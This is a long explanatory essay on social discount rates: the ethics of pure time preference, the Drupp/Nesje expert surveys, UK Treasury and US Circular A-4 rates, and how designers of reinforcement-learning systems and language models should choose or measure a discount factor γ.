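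The usual reply is that impatience within a life affects one person, who gets both the early benefit and the later harm. A person who smokes today and falls ill at sixty harms themselves, but a generation that drains an aquifer harms other people, whose preferences were never considered. Marglin's argument explains who gets to decide better than it explains what they ought to decide. Citizens might also vote for a lower discount rate than the one they apply to their own purchases, since they can care about their descendants and still find it hard to save.

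Nordhaus argues from market returns, so he does not need to show that impatience is morally justified. If ordinary investments return 5.5% a year, €4,700 invested today grows to €1 million in a century. Spending €249,000 today to prevent €1 million of damage in a century, as Stern's rate allows, looks like a bad deal for the later people, who would have about €53 million if someone invested the money for them instead.

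That comparison works only if somebody makes the investment and passes on the proceeds. Cowen and Parfit objected that the possibility of compensation does not help people who never receive it. A planner can account for lost investments directly, by counting what else the money would have produced. One of the surveyed philosophers made this point against adjusting the discount rate.

The 5.5% return also includes a reward for taking risks. Freeman and Groom's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), written for the UK Treasury, looked at inflation-protected government bonds, whose yields in June 2026 ranged from 1.7% a year over ten years to 2.2% over thirty. At 2%, preventing €1 million of damage a century from now is worth €138,000 today, much closer to Stern's figure than to Nordhaus's. A market rate also can't determine δ on its own. With growth of 2%, a return of 5.5% fits δ = 1.5%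 and η = 2 as well as it fits δ = 0.1% and η = 2.7.

**Special ties.** Parents may do more for their own children than for strangers, and a generation might similarly owe more to its children and grandchildren than to people in the year 3000. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen defended a version of this view in *The Only Ethical Argument for Positive δ?* (2022). His argument is agent-relative, meaning that the reasons depend on who is acting. On his view, later people's welfare matters just as much in itself, but the present generation has extra reasons to promote the welfare of those close to it.

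Parfit had raised two objections. Ties weaken over a few generations until none are left, so they cannot support a constant rate that continues forever. They also justify helping kin first more readily than harming others for kin's sake. A mother may feed her own child before a stranger's, but she may not poison the stranger's child to do it. Mogensen responds to these objections and then points out further limits of the view, which he thinks largely disappear when the global community makes the decision as a whole, as with climate change. For example, a national government that favours kin has to ask whether its citizens' great-grandchildren are closer to it than foreigners alive today, but this question does not arise for humanity as a whole.

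Even if the argument succeeds, it supports a declining δ. One philosopher surveyed by Nesje and colleagues appealed to the Confucian idea of "differentiated love" and wanted a positive rate that reaches zero within a few generations. If δ is 1% for 75 years and zero afterwards, the weight on welfare falls to 47% and stays there, whereas at a constant 1% it falls to 0.7% after 500 years. The drawback of a declining rate is that each generation will want to favour its own near successors, and so will want to revise the plan it inherited.

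### Would δ = 0 demand too much of people now?

The remaining argument for discounting troubled economists most, including some who found discounting distasteful. If later people's welfare counts equally and investment is productive, the present generation may have to live in near-poverty to benefit its richer descendants.

The problem appears in a simple economy where annual output is 5% of capital, whatever people do not consume adds to capital, and utility is logarithmic (η = 1). Under the Ramsey rule, consumption should then grow at g = 5% − δ. In the long run, capital must grow at the same rate as consumption. Capital grows by 5% a year minus the fraction of it that people consume, so that fraction must equal δ. Since output is 5% of capital, people consume a share δ/5% of output.

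They save 70% of their output at δ = 1.5% and 98% at Stern's 0.1%. In response to Stern's review, the economist Partha Dasgupta made much the same calculation with a 4% return and got a saving rate of 97.5%. Real economies save around a quarter of their output.

At δ = 0 the formula sets consumption to zero forever, which cannot be the best plan, and no best plan exists. If people cut consumption from 10% of output to 5%, it would halve at first, but its annual growth rate would be a quarter of a percentage point higher. Consumption would catch up with the 10% plan after 277 years and total welfare after about 555 years, and the 5% plan would stay ahead from then on. By the same reasoning, 2.5% is better than 5%, and so on without end. This difficulty is separate from the impossibility theorems about ranking endless streams of welfare, which do not depend on how productive investment is.

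The economist Tjalling Koopmans found in the 1960s that some growth models have no best plan at δ = 0. He concluded that nobody should fix δ on principle before finding out what it implies. In 1999, the economist Kenneth Arrow gave a starker example, in which only the first generation can invest and its investment pays every later generation a small return. With no discounting and no last generation, each euro invested does unlimited good and takes only a limited amount of welfare from the first generation, so however much that generation invests, it ought to invest more. One surveyed philosopher had the same worry about "hair shirt" outcomes.

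A higher η reduces the saving required of people today, because it gives a loss to poorer people now more weight relative to a gain to richer people later. In the same economy, the share of output that people consume is 1 − (1 − δ/5%)/η.

| η | Share consumed at δ = 0 | At δ = 0.1% | At δ = 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no best plan | 2% | 30% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 35% | 53% |
| 2 | 50% | 51% | 65% |
| 3 | 67% | 67% | 77% |

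With η = 2 a best plan exists even at δ = 0, and people consume half of output. But η also determines how much to help poor people today. At η = 2 a euro does four times as much good for someone with half the income, and at η = 3 it does eight times as much. A planner who adopts a high η to justify less saving by the present generation should therefore also favour much more redistribution among people alive now. If growth continues at 2%, an η of 3 also gives a discount rate on goods of at least 6%, so climate damage to richer descendants gets very little weight. Nordhaus used a high η in this way to recover his original advice with Stern's δ.

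The extreme saving rates also depend on the assumption that capital always earns 5%, however much of it there is, and the 98% figure results more from this assumption than from impartiality. In the textbook growth model, each additional machine adds less output than the one before, and long-run growth comes from technology. If capital earns a third of income, wears out at 5% a year and technology raises incomes by 1.5% a year, with a constant population and η = 1, the best long-run saving rate is about 33% at δ = 0.1% and 27% at δ = 1.5%. People would save somewhat more than they do now but still consume most of their income.

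Parfit and Arrow both proposed another solution, which is to rank outcomes with δ = 0 but deny that people must always bring about the best one. Morality may permit a generation to give its own interests extra weight, as it permits a person to keep some of their salary when others need it more. On this view, a society might limit its sacrifice by capping its saving rate, for instance at 30%. In the economy with a constant 5% return, incomes would still grow by 1.5% a year and double within 47 years.

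A cap and a discount rate can lead to quite different choices. A cap limits how much the present generation has to give up, whereas a discount rate makes later harms count for less even when avoiding them would take almost no sacrifice. If nuclear waste would not leak for 800 years, that delay gives someone with a δ of 1.5% a reason to bury it carelessly, but not someone who is only worried about excessive sacrifice.

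### What experts answer when someone asks for a number

*Discounting Disentangled* (2018) reports a survey by Moritz Drupp, Mark Freeman, Ben Groom and Frikk Nesje of economists who had published on discounting. They asked separately about δ, η, growth, interest rates and the overall rate for projects lasting at least a hundred years. The same four then asked philosophers identical questions and compared their answers with the economists' (Nesje et al.).

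| | Economists | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Replies, out of people approached | 197 of 627 | 29 of 46 |
| Gave at least one number | 185 | 15 |
| Overall rate, median | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Overall rate, mean | 2.27% | 2.27% |
| δ, median | 0.5% | 0% |
| δ, mean | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Share answering δ = 0 | 25% | 64% |
| η, median | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Weight on ethical over market considerations, mean | 61.5% | 78.5% |

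Zero was the most common answer for δ in both groups. Zero was much more common among philosophers, but a few high answers raised the philosophers' mean to 0.9%. The respondents also gave the lowest and highest overall rates they could accept. A rate of 2% was acceptable to 77% of the economists and all but one of the philosophers who answered, more than any other rate. Fewer than two-thirds of either group could accept 3%.

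The philosophers' numbers come from very few people. Some questions drew only ten answers, and with at most fifteen respondents, 64% is no more than nine people. A statistical test found no difference between the groups' overall rates, but with so few respondents it could easily have missed one. Nesje and colleagues therefore give more weight to the written comments, which 28 of the 29 philosophers supplied.

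The agreement also rests on different combinations of values. Among people who answered both questions, the median philosopher has δ = 0.075% and η = 1.25, and the median economist has δ = 0.5% and η = 1. If consumption grows by 1.7% a year, both give exactly 2.2% under the Ramsey rule, because the philosopher's greater concern for equality makes up for the lower δ. If growth stopped, most of the agreement would disappear. The philosopher's rate would be 0.075% and the economist's 0.5%, which would give a benefit a century away weights of 93% and 61%. One philosopher in the survey expected climate change to push growth into a range between +2% and −2%.

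Nesje and colleagues put the two median views into an updated version of Nordhaus's DICE model. With either view, the model's best path leads to about 1.4°C of warming by the end of the century, and a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 does slightly more than $200 of damage. The best path in Nordhaus's 2018 version allowed about 3.5°C. The experts' discount rates explain only part of the difference, because the update also changed how DICE models the climate and the damage from warming.

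Only 21% of the economists and 22% of the philosophers surveyed recommended the rate given by the Ramsey rule, δ + ηg. The economists' recommendations averaged about one percentage point below the rule, and several economists cited uncertainty about growth as a reason to go lower. Half of the philosophers recommended a rate equal to their own forecast of the risk-free interest rate, compared with 27% of economists, although none of the philosophers thought that market rates alone should determine the discount rate.

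The written comments show larger differences. Economists mostly proposed refinements, such as higher future prices for scarce natural goods or an explicit treatment of risk. Many philosophers rejected adding up welfare over time altogether. Some thought in terms of rights and duties, and one wanted η to be zero for "wrongful harm" to later people and 1.5 for everything else. Another preferred an index of whether environmental conditions will last.

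Respondents in both groups also suggested giving more weight to worse-off generations, whenever they live. This rule gives later people less weight while incomes grow, much as discounting does, but more weight if later people are poorer. One philosopher thought that politicians and citizens should deliberate about the discount rate, because no small group of experts has the standing to choose it.

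### What governments use

The Green Book, the UK Treasury's manual for appraising public projects, has long set δ at 0.5%. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the guidance in force from February until October, set a headline rate of 3.5%. This was the sum of δ = 0.5%, a separate 1% for catastrophic and systemic risk, and 2% for growth (η = 1 times a growth rate of 2%). The rate declined for projects lasting more than 30 years because future growth is uncertain.

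For projects lasting more than 50 years, officials also had to repeat the calculation with δ = 0. The Treasury based this on Stern's conclusion that pure time preference was not ethically defensible for large, irreversible transfers of wealth from the future to the present. The difference between the two results showed how much of the transfer was due to δ.

Freeman and Groom, who had also run both expert surveys, recommended in June 2026 that the Treasury keep δ at 0.5%. They listed 0 and 0.5% as the plausible values. They wrote that some theories of welfare require zero and leave fairness as a separate question, while others allow a positive rate. They added that good evidence on what society prefers is scarce. They based their choice of 0.5% on that evidence and expert opinion.

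Their other changes cut the headline rate to 3%. They lowered the growth rate from 2% to 1.5%, because the old figure was an average for 1949 to 1999, and raised η to 1.25. They also subtracted 0.5 percentage points because the chance of rare economic disasters is a reason to save more as a precaution. This gives 0.5 + 1.25 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.875%. They rounded that up to 2% after comparing it with bond yields, their survey and other countries' guidance. They then added 1 percentage point because the typical public project pays off best when the economy is doing well.

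They advised the Treasury to drop the test with δ = 0, because they thought a present value should be a single number that reflects the government's best judgement of social welfare. Officials would instead publish the undiscounted costs and benefits for each year, so that ministers can discuss fairness between generations separately. Projects lasting more than 125 years would need a full welfare analysis, because tiny changes in the discount rate have very large effects over such long periods.

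| Years ahead | February 2026 guidance | Same, with δ = 0 | Freeman and Groom, standard projects | Freeman and Groom, projects that pay off in disasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 31–75 | 3.0% | 2.57% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| 76–125 | 2.5% | 2.14% | 2.25% | 0.75% |
| Weight of a benefit 100 years away | 5.1% | 7.7% | 7.8% | 34% |

The proposed standard rates give a benefit a century away almost the same weight as the old test did with δ = 0. Setting δ to zero in the new rates as well would raise that weight to about 12.7%, so dropping the test still removes information. The type of project has a larger effect. Pandemic preparedness, which Freeman and Groom class as social insurance, gets more than four times the weight of a standard project equally far in the future, with the same δ, because its benefits come when people need them most. These rates all apply to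 money, and only the 0.5% for δ would carry over to an AI system that is already rewarded for welfare.

The Treasury announced on 4 September 2026 that it would cut the headline rate to 3%, as Parashuraman reported for Reuters. It published its full response with the Budget on 28 October. According to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works, ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and agreed to review the rate every five years. York's announcement covers the headline rate but not δ or the test with δ = 0.

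The United States has no official δ. Its guidance for federal regulators, Circular A-4, bases discount rates on market returns. The 2003 version required agencies to use both 3%, from the long-run yield on government bonds, and 7%, from the average return on private capital. It acknowledged that people's impatience about their own consumption may be a poor guide to choices between generations, and let agencies also use a lower but positive rate when a rule affects later generations.

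In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced the two rates, 3% and 7%, with a default of 2% that declines in the distant future. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke that guidance and reinstate the 2003 version. A benefit a century away counts for about 14% as much as the same benefit today at a rate of 2%, 5% at 3% and 0.1% at 7%. Nesje and colleagues cite a calculation by the first Trump administration in which moving from 3% to 7% cut the estimated damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide by a factor of seven. New York State raised its estimate from $40 to $125 a tonne by using 2% instead of 3%.

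## Which reasons for discounting hold for an AI designer?

The designers of a forest program with yearly steps might defend a γ of 0.99 by saying that training was stable, the world may end, nobody can foresee the next century, rational agents discount, money earns interest, and people are impatient. If the reward tracks everyone's welfare and has no end date, each of these reasons has to justify giving a person who lives in a hundred years 37% of the weight of a person alive today. Most of them instead justify something the designers can put in another part of the system.

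| Reason for discounting | Where it belongs | What it supports for γ in the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Faster convergence, less noise | The training procedure | Nothing |
| The process may end | The chance that later people exist | One minus the true hazard rate |
| Poor foresight | The probabilities of outcomes | At most a rough stand-in |
| Rational choice | Assumptions about endless futures | Some fading in the very long run, at any speed |
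| Returns on investment | The actions open to the system | Nothing, if the reward is welfare |
| People's own impatience | Predictions of what people will do | A lower γ for their own benefits only |

Special ties to near descendants would justify at most a discount factor γ that rises to 1 within a few generations. The fear of excessive sacrifice is a better reason to cap sacrifice than to discount the future.

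### Training with one factor and judging with another

Convergence and noise are properties of an algorithm, so neither determines what later people's welfare is worth. They can still justify a low γ during training, as long as the designers don't use the same γ to decide which trained system is best.

The discount that produces the best behaviour can differ greatly from the weight a designer gives to later steps. White (2017), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, treats the discount as part of the task, separate from the environment, and lets it vary from step to step. Her simulated taxi loses 1 point for almost every step and a little extra for turning, with the extra doubled when a passenger is on board. With γ = 0 at the moment of pickup, the ride after it has no weight, so the taxi saves turns on the way to the passenger but needs more of them afterwards, and loses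 8 points in total. With γ = 0.1 at pickup and 0.99 elsewhere, it finds the best route, which loses 7.7. White compared the routes by their undiscounted totals, so the 0.1 was useful because it produced the best route, not because the ride matters a tenth as much as the drive to collect the passenger.

Designers can do the same with a system that affects later people. They choose a discount factor for judging results, based on a yearly rate they are willing to defend. They then train several systems with whatever discount factors work, run each in the same simulator, and compare the results using the factor they chose for judging.

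Suppose the stock in Clark's fishery starts at half of K and the designers judge outcomes using a discount rate of 0.1% a year. Each system fishes the stock down to its preferred level and then catches only the yearly growth.

| Yearly rate used in training | Stock kept, as a share of K | Rounds that guarantee a hundredfold cut in error | Score at 0.1%, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
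| 0.1% | 48% | 4,600 | 100% |
| 0.5% | 42% | 920 | 98% |
| 1% | 33% | 460 | 91% |
| 1.5% | 25% | 310 | 78% |
| 3% | 0 | 150 | 7% |

Training at a 0.5% discount rate takes a fifth of the rounds and loses 2% of the value, which is a good tradeoff. At 3%, the system destroys the stock, which is obvious from its score.

The length of the test matters as much as the discount factor used for judging, because a short test also acts as a planning horizon and can undo the effect of a carefully chosen γ. At 0.1% a year, the first century holds only about 10% of the total weight. If the designers stopped the simulation after 100 years, the system trained at 1% would score higher than the one trained at 0.1%, because the score would include its extra catch but not the smaller stock it left.

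In theory, designers could train at any γ and lose nothing. Pitis proves that for every γ below 1 there is a reward function that makes the same policy optimal. It is

R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γ · E[U*(s′)]

where U*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and following the best plan afterwards, and s′ is the next state. Lowering γ adds a bonus to the reward for the value of whatever the action leaves behind. A forest program with γ = 0.5 could therefore protect the forest for centuries, if its reward for each felling already reflected the loss to later people. The difficulty is that the designers would need to know U*, which is what the training was supposed to find. Still, nobody can read a system's concern for later people from γ without also looking at the reward.

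### Matching γ to the true hazard rate

The chance that the process ends is the only engineering reason for discounting that also carries moral weight, but it justifies only a γ that matches the actual chance. With yearly steps, γ = 0.99 means a 1% chance each year that everything ends, or 63% within a century. A designer who puts the risk at 10% a century needs a γ of about 0.9989, and one who puts it at 1% a century needs about 0.9999.

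The relevant hazard is the one facing the people affected, which may be very different from the one facing the system. Suppose a forestry agency replaces its software every ten years on average. The program then has a 10% chance of ending each year, which suggests γ = 0.9. But people will still walk in the forest after the software is replaced, and replacing it doesn't restore the trees that the old program felled. At γ = 0.9, a walker a century from now would have about 0.003% of the weight of a walker today. Designers can also count the same danger twice, by simulating fires or wars that end the benefits and then discounting for them as well.

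Nobody knows the true hazard rate for humanity, and this uncertainty changes the formula. Ali (2023), in *Non-exponential Reward Discounting in Reinforcement Learning*, links a known, constant hazard to an ordinary γ and an unknown hazard to hyperbolic discounting, which is steep over short delays and shallow over long ones. Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, give the mathematics, which comes from a 1998 proof by Peter Sozou. If the hazard rate is λ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−λt). If λ itself follows an exponential distribution with mean k, the average chance of survival is

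1 / (1 + kt)

With k = 1%, the chance of surviving a century is 50%, compared with 37% when the hazard is known to be exactly 1%. Over a thousand years, the chances are 9% and 0.005%. Nearly all the survivors are cases in which the hazard turns out to be low, so designers who put their average estimate into a fixed γ give far too little weight to the distant future.

A system that uses this formula should also lower its estimate of the hazard the longer it survives. After a hundred years without disaster, the average estimate falls from 1% to 0.5%, and a system that makes this update will keep to its original plan. If it instead resets k to 1% each year, it will keep changing its plan.

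Ali proposes estimating hazard rates with survival analysis, the statistical methods medical researchers use to study how long patients live, and then choosing γ to match. This could work for an agent that dies thousands of times in simulation. Humanity has no such record, so a γ based on extinction risk will rest on somebody's judgement, which the designers can at least write down.

Like a fixed δ, a fixed γ leaves out any effect the system has on the hazard. Suppose the yearly hazard is 0.2%, each year of civilisation has a welfare of 1, and a prevention programme halves the hazard but lowers welfare by 1% every year. The expected total is 500 without the programme and 990 with it. A planner with γ fixed at 0.998 calculates 500 without the programme and 495 with it, so it rejects the programme. In White's form of discounting, the factor can depend on the state, the action and what happens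 next, so designers can use the actual chance of survival under each choice.

### Poor foresight

Poor foresight affects the probability of an outcome but not its value. Suppose planners compare many projects whose true effects vary around zero. Their forecasts contain errors, and for each year ahead the variance of those errors grows by 2% of the variance of the true effects. The best estimate of an effect t years away is then the forecast multiplied by 1/(1 + 0.02t), which is half the forecast at 50 years and a third at 100. Planners who use these estimates will act as if they discounted hyperbolically, even though they count everyone's welfare equally.

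The economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson built a model of human choice in which agents seem impatient because they forecast imperfectly. These agents discount less when they have more experience with the subject, are more intelligent or think for longer. On this account, better forecasts should make an agent more patient, so a γ that designers chose to make up for a poor forest model would be too low once they had a better model.

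*In Defence of Temporal Discounting in Longtermist Ethics* accepts discounting as part of a procedure for making decisions but not as a standard for judging outcomes. It argues that people today are uncertain whether particular later people will exist, what they will want and how present actions will affect them. It therefore recommends caring for children and grandchildren and leaving great-grandchildren to the grandchildren, who will understand their needs better. That works for schools and roads, which each generation can rebuild, but it fails when people today drain an aquifer or drive a fish species extinct, because their grandchildren cannot undo the loss.

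Discounting is a tolerable substitute for explicit probabilities when forecasts of all the options get worse at about the same rate and later people can correct mistakes. It fails when some distant effects are easy to foresee, as in Cowen and Parfit's example of nuclear waste.

It also fails when forecasts err in one direction. Quiggin (2007), in *Discounting the future, yet again*, notes that analysts of public projects often use rates as high as 8% or 10%, and that these rates select projects reasonably well. He calls this being right for the wrong reasons, because engineers who favour a project tend to overstate its returns, mostly by ignoring things that might go wrong, and the high rate offsets their optimism.

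A higher discount rate corrects for optimism unevenly, though. If forecasters overstate every benefit by a quarter, the right correction is to cut all of them by 20%. Discounting at 8% instead of 3% cuts a benefit five years away by 21% and one fifty years away by 91%. It also shrinks late costs, such as dismantling a power station, which optimistic forecasters have probably understated already. Designers of an AI system with an over-optimistic simulator would do better to correct the simulator.

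### Does rational choice require discounting?

Some economists have derived discounting from general principles of choice, which might suggest that a system with no discounting is irrational. Koopmans published the first such derivation in 1960. He assumed that every endless stream of consumption can be assigned a number that ranks it against the others, and that this number changes only slightly if consumption changes slightly in every period. He also assumed that how people rank one part of a stream does not depend on the rest. His stationarity assumption was that if two streams have the same consumption in the first period, removing that period and moving the rest one period earlier does not change their ranking.

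Koopmans derived impatience from other assumptions. With a slightly stronger form of independence, the number used to rank outcomes over time has to be a discounted sum with a constant factor γ below 1. Stationarity makes each period count γ times as much as the one before. If γ were 1 or more, gaining a cent in every period forever would have unlimited value, so a tiny change in each period would have a huge effect on the ranking. The assumption that small changes have small effects rules this out, so γ must be below 1.

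Pitis starts from choices between policies whose results depend on chance, and uses seven axioms:

1. An agent that prefers A to B does not also prefer B to A.
2. If A is not better than B, and B is not better than C, then A is not better than C.
3. Mixing two options with the same chance of some third option does not change which is better.
4. If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is better than B, and another is worse.
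5. Two policies are equally good if they lead to identical behaviour from the starting point.
6. The ranking of plans just before an action matches their ranking just after it.
7. As an agent follows one policy for longer before switching to another, the value approaches that of following the first policy forever.

The first six axioms lead to a formula in which each action has its own reward and its own discount factor, which can be any positive number, even above 1. Only the seventh, which Pitis calls horizon continuity and describes as a mild form of impatience, requires discounting in the long run.

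Unlike breaking the first axiom, breaking the seventh does not leave an agent with contradictory preferences. For example, someone might think that draining an aquifer is just as bad in 10,000 years as in 100, if equally many people would depend on it from then on. For that person, the gap in value between protecting the aquifer for n years before draining it and protecting it permanently never closes, however large n gets. This view causes mathematical trouble, but it is consistent.

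Horizon continuity is convenient because it lets an agent judge an endless policy by its first n steps. Pitis uses it to prove that if any optimal policy exists, there is one that follows the same rule at every step. If people are certain to exist forever, the assumption is also an ethical one, because it makes the fate of everyone after some date almost irrelevant.

Designers can accept all seven axioms without discounting later welfare. If each year brings at least a 0.1% chance of extinction, whatever the system does, and yearly welfare has an upper limit, the expected welfare after year n shrinks towards zero as n grows, even with γ = 1. Pitis proves that the axioms hold for undiscounted tasks that end. The axioms also hold for γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.999999, so they don't justify choosing 0.99 in particular.

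Economists more often treat discounting as permissible than as required. The economist Bryan Caplan considers any discounting of future utility irrational. In *Escaping Paternalism Book Club Rizzo and Whitman Response Part 1*, Rizzo and Whitman reply that his view is uncommon, and that both neoclassical and behavioural economists allow discounting and object only to inconsistent rates.

Even the case for requiring a constant rate is weaker than it looks. *A new argument for EDU* describes exponential discounting (a fixed γ) as the usual axioms for choice under risk plus stationarity. In *Against discount rates* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky warns that any other curve puts an agent in conflict with its future selves. That is true if the weight depends only on the delay, but not always if it also depends on the date. Suppose a planner discounts only for a hazard that is 2% a year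 for the next fifty years and 0.1% after that. The planner prefers a benefit of 100 in year 10 to 101 in year 11, but prefers 101 in year 61 to 100 in year 60. These preferences violate stationarity, yet the planner will still hold the second one when year 60 arrives.

### What a fixed γ cannot represent

Pitis also gives an example of reasonable preferences that no fixed γ can express. An agent walks along a cliff forever on a low, middle or high path. Staying on the low path is worth 100, the high path 50 and the middle path 0. The agent can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back. Jumping from the middle path to the low one is worth 80 now and 70 one step later. Going from the high path to the low one, via the middle, is worth 70 now and 60 one step later.

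With γ = 0.9, the values of delayed jumps determine the reward for each step. On the middle path, jumping now is worth 80 and jumping after one more step is worth 70, so the reward for that step must be 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2. On the high path, the corresponding values are 70 and 60, so the reward must be 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3. Repeated forever, these rewards have a discounted total of −20 for the middle path and −30 for the high one. The middle path should be worth 0 and the high path 50, so the fixed γ reverses their order. This happens at every γ below 1, because the reward for the middle step is always 10 × (1 − γ) more than the reward for the high step.

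The agent still makes the best choice by going straight down to the low path. But if a fence above the low path blocks the way to it, an agent that relies on these rewards will leave the high path for the worthless middle one. This matters for trained systems because they often miss the best plan, and their objective then has to rank the second-best plans correctly.

The preferences can be represented if the discount factor varies between steps. One solution uses 0.5 for a step along the high path, 0.875 for a step along the middle path and 0.9 for the other moves. The prevention programme also needed a variable discount factor, because the weight of later years depended on what the planner did now.

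### Should an AI copy people's impatience?

In January 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about discounting on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky accepted discounting for inflation, for returns on other investments and for the risk that a catastrophe destroys the beneficiaries. But he objected to the idea that clean water for a poor family in 2008 is in itself 5% more important than clean water for a similar family in 2009, and compared this view to racial discrimination.

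Yudkowsky then applied the argument to the past, as Cowen and Parfit had with Cleopatra. At a discount rate of 5% a year, one person in 1600 counts for as much as about 1.2 billion people in 2008. He argued that anyone who would not sacrifice that many people to save the philosopher Giordano Bruno, burned at the stake in 1600, does not really hold such a rate. He also relayed Carl Shulman's argument that an AI with this rate would have a nearly infinite incentive to search for time travel. Commenters replied that the AI would not search if it knew the search was hopeless, and that an AI with no discounting might be just as fixated on escaping the end of the universe.

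As one commenter summarised Hanson's post *For Discount Rates*, people today know little about what later people will need, so they should pass on resources and let later people decide. Hanson commented that people do little for their ancestors, although they could easily honour their wishes, and that people at different times want to allocate resources differently. He suggested deals across time, in which people today invest for later people, who agree to remember and revere them. But later people can't negotiate or refuse such a deal.

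Both positions accept that a project should do better than investing the money instead. *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost Benefit Analysis* calls this the opportunity cost argument and notes that it gives the same discount rate as its rival principle only under very special circumstances. An AI designer can avoid choosing between the two principles by adding investment to the actions the system can take. A forest program that can sell timber and pay the proceeds into a fund for later residents will compare the fund with standing trees, at whatever γ its designers defend. If the designers instead build the fund's return into γ, they face Cowen and Parfit's objection about compensation that nobody pays.

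Another commenter defended the 5% rate by arguing that consumers who would give up $1.05 next year for $1 today want the very rate that Yudkowsky finds absurd. But those consumers are trading their own money, and Yudkowsky's example involves two different families. Sung, in *Time Bias and Altruism*, describes the bias towards the near future as caring less about what is good or bad for oneself the later it happens. Podgorski, in *Rationality and Time Bias*, finds even this bias surprisingly hard to justify. A budgeting assistant could reasonably respect its user's wish to spend now, but a forest program's choices affect other people.

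People's measured rates also vary with what is at stake for them. Viscusi, Huber and Bell (2008), in *Estimating Discount Rates for Environmental Quality from Utility-Based Choice Experiments*, surveyed 2,914 Americans about water quality. Respondents discounted very steeply at first and much less later. Those who visited lakes and rivers had low rates, while those who did not had consistently high rates and placed little value on the water. A γ learned from the whole sample would therefore depend on how many respondents visited lakes and rivers. Averaging the rates cannot satisfy both groups, a problem Pitis (2023) addressed for systems that serve several people.

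Observing behaviour may not reveal a discount factor. Pitis proved that for every γ below 1, some reward function explains the same optimal behaviour. Someone who skips physical therapy may be impatient or may hate the exercises, and an AI that sees only the skipped sessions can't tell which. It needs other evidence about what the person values, such as choices between known sums of money.

Moore and colleagues model a health app that decides when to remind a patient why therapy is worthwhile. The app uses an estimate of the patient's discounting to predict what the patient will do, and has a separate discount factor in its own objective. Suppose therapy gives a reward of 1 after ten steps, television gives 0.3 after one, and the patient discounts hyperbolically with k = 0.5. Television is then worth 0.20 to the patient and therapy 0.17. If a reminder lowers k to 0.2, therapy is worth 0.33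 and television 0.25. An app that adopted the patient's k of 0.5 as its own would recommend television, so the estimate is better used for prediction.

Even for prediction, the discount factor γ is hard to estimate well. In experiments with simulated patients in small problems, when the app also had to learn how the environment worked, it did better with a fixed exponential γ calculated from the patient's hyperbolic discount rate k than with the correct hyperbolic model. It did worse when it learned γ during use than when it kept the fixed value, especially early on, when it had little data.

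## Do today's language models discount the future?

An engineer can look up the discount factor of a forest program, but it is harder to tell how large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, discount the future. Their training usually gives no weight to anything that happens after a conversation or task ends. Yet when a trained model is offered a choice between $100 now and more money later, its choices imply a discount rate. In the largest recent test, models choosing for a user discounted money at 4% to 11% a year. On a standard questionnaire, several models were more patient than people, some models from 2023 and early 2024 were less patient, and others answered too inconsistently to have a rate.

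### What the training rewards

A company first trains a language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large collection of text. This stage has no reward and no γ. In the later reinforcement learning stage, the model writes an answer or works through a task, such as fixing a bug, and a grader scores the result. The grader may be a program that runs tests on the code or a second network, called a reward model, that predicts which answers people will rate highly. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

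In reinforcement learning for language models, each token is a step, and each answer or task is an episode. Engineers usually set γ = 1 within the episode, or use an algorithm that has no discount factor and gives every token credit for the same final score, though companies do not publish every setting for their newest models. The practical reason is that the score arrives at the end, so a discount would shrink it once for every token on the way and mostly teach the model to write less. With γ = 0.99, the first token of a 1,000-token answer would get credit for only 0.004% of the score. Even with γ = 0.9999, the first token of a 10,000-token solution would get 37%.

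This γ discounts reward per token, and the episode ends long before anyone in the next generation is born, so it does not determine how much later people count. Suppose a town asks a model to plan its flood defences for the next century. If the model was trained on similar requests, its score depended on the grader's opinion of the plan at the time, and a flood in 2100 could not change it. Later people's interests can still affect the score indirectly if the grader prefers plans that protect them, but their weight then depends on the grader's judgement and is not set by any parameter.

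### Why a model's preferences can differ from its objective

A language model's time preference is a pattern in its choices, so researchers can measure it without assuming that the model wants anything. Training rewards a model for what it does within episodes, where many time preferences would lead to the same behaviour. For example, a model that would take $100 today over $150 next year and a model that would wait for the $150 can fix the same bug and get the same score. Unless the training tasks include choices between sooner and later outcomes, the reward has no direct effect on how the model makes such choices.

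The model's answers also draw on its pretraining text, which includes finance textbooks, advice on saving, arguments about climate policy, and reports of experiments in which people chose between money now and money later. Human raters may also prefer answers that sound prudent. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) warn against treating a reward model as a description of the language model's own values. They argue that models may develop preferences that neither copy the training data nor follow the reward.

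A model that appears to discount the future may only be repeating what it has read. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, changed the wording of the classic experiments they borrowed, but they could not rule out that models had memorised the original studies. For a user who follows the model's advice, the origin of the answer matters less than whether the model would give the same answer in a new situation, which researchers can test.

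### Four ways to measure it

In all the main tests, researchers offer a model a smaller sum sooner or a larger one later, then look for the point at which its choice switches.

Ross and colleagues asked nine models to choose between $1,000 at a later date, from one month to 50 years away, and a smaller sum now. They repeated each choice 100 times and looked for the immediate sum at which the model switched from one option to the other. They fitted the hyperbolic formula, in which a sum A after a delay D is worth A / (1 + kD) today, so a larger k means steeper discounting.

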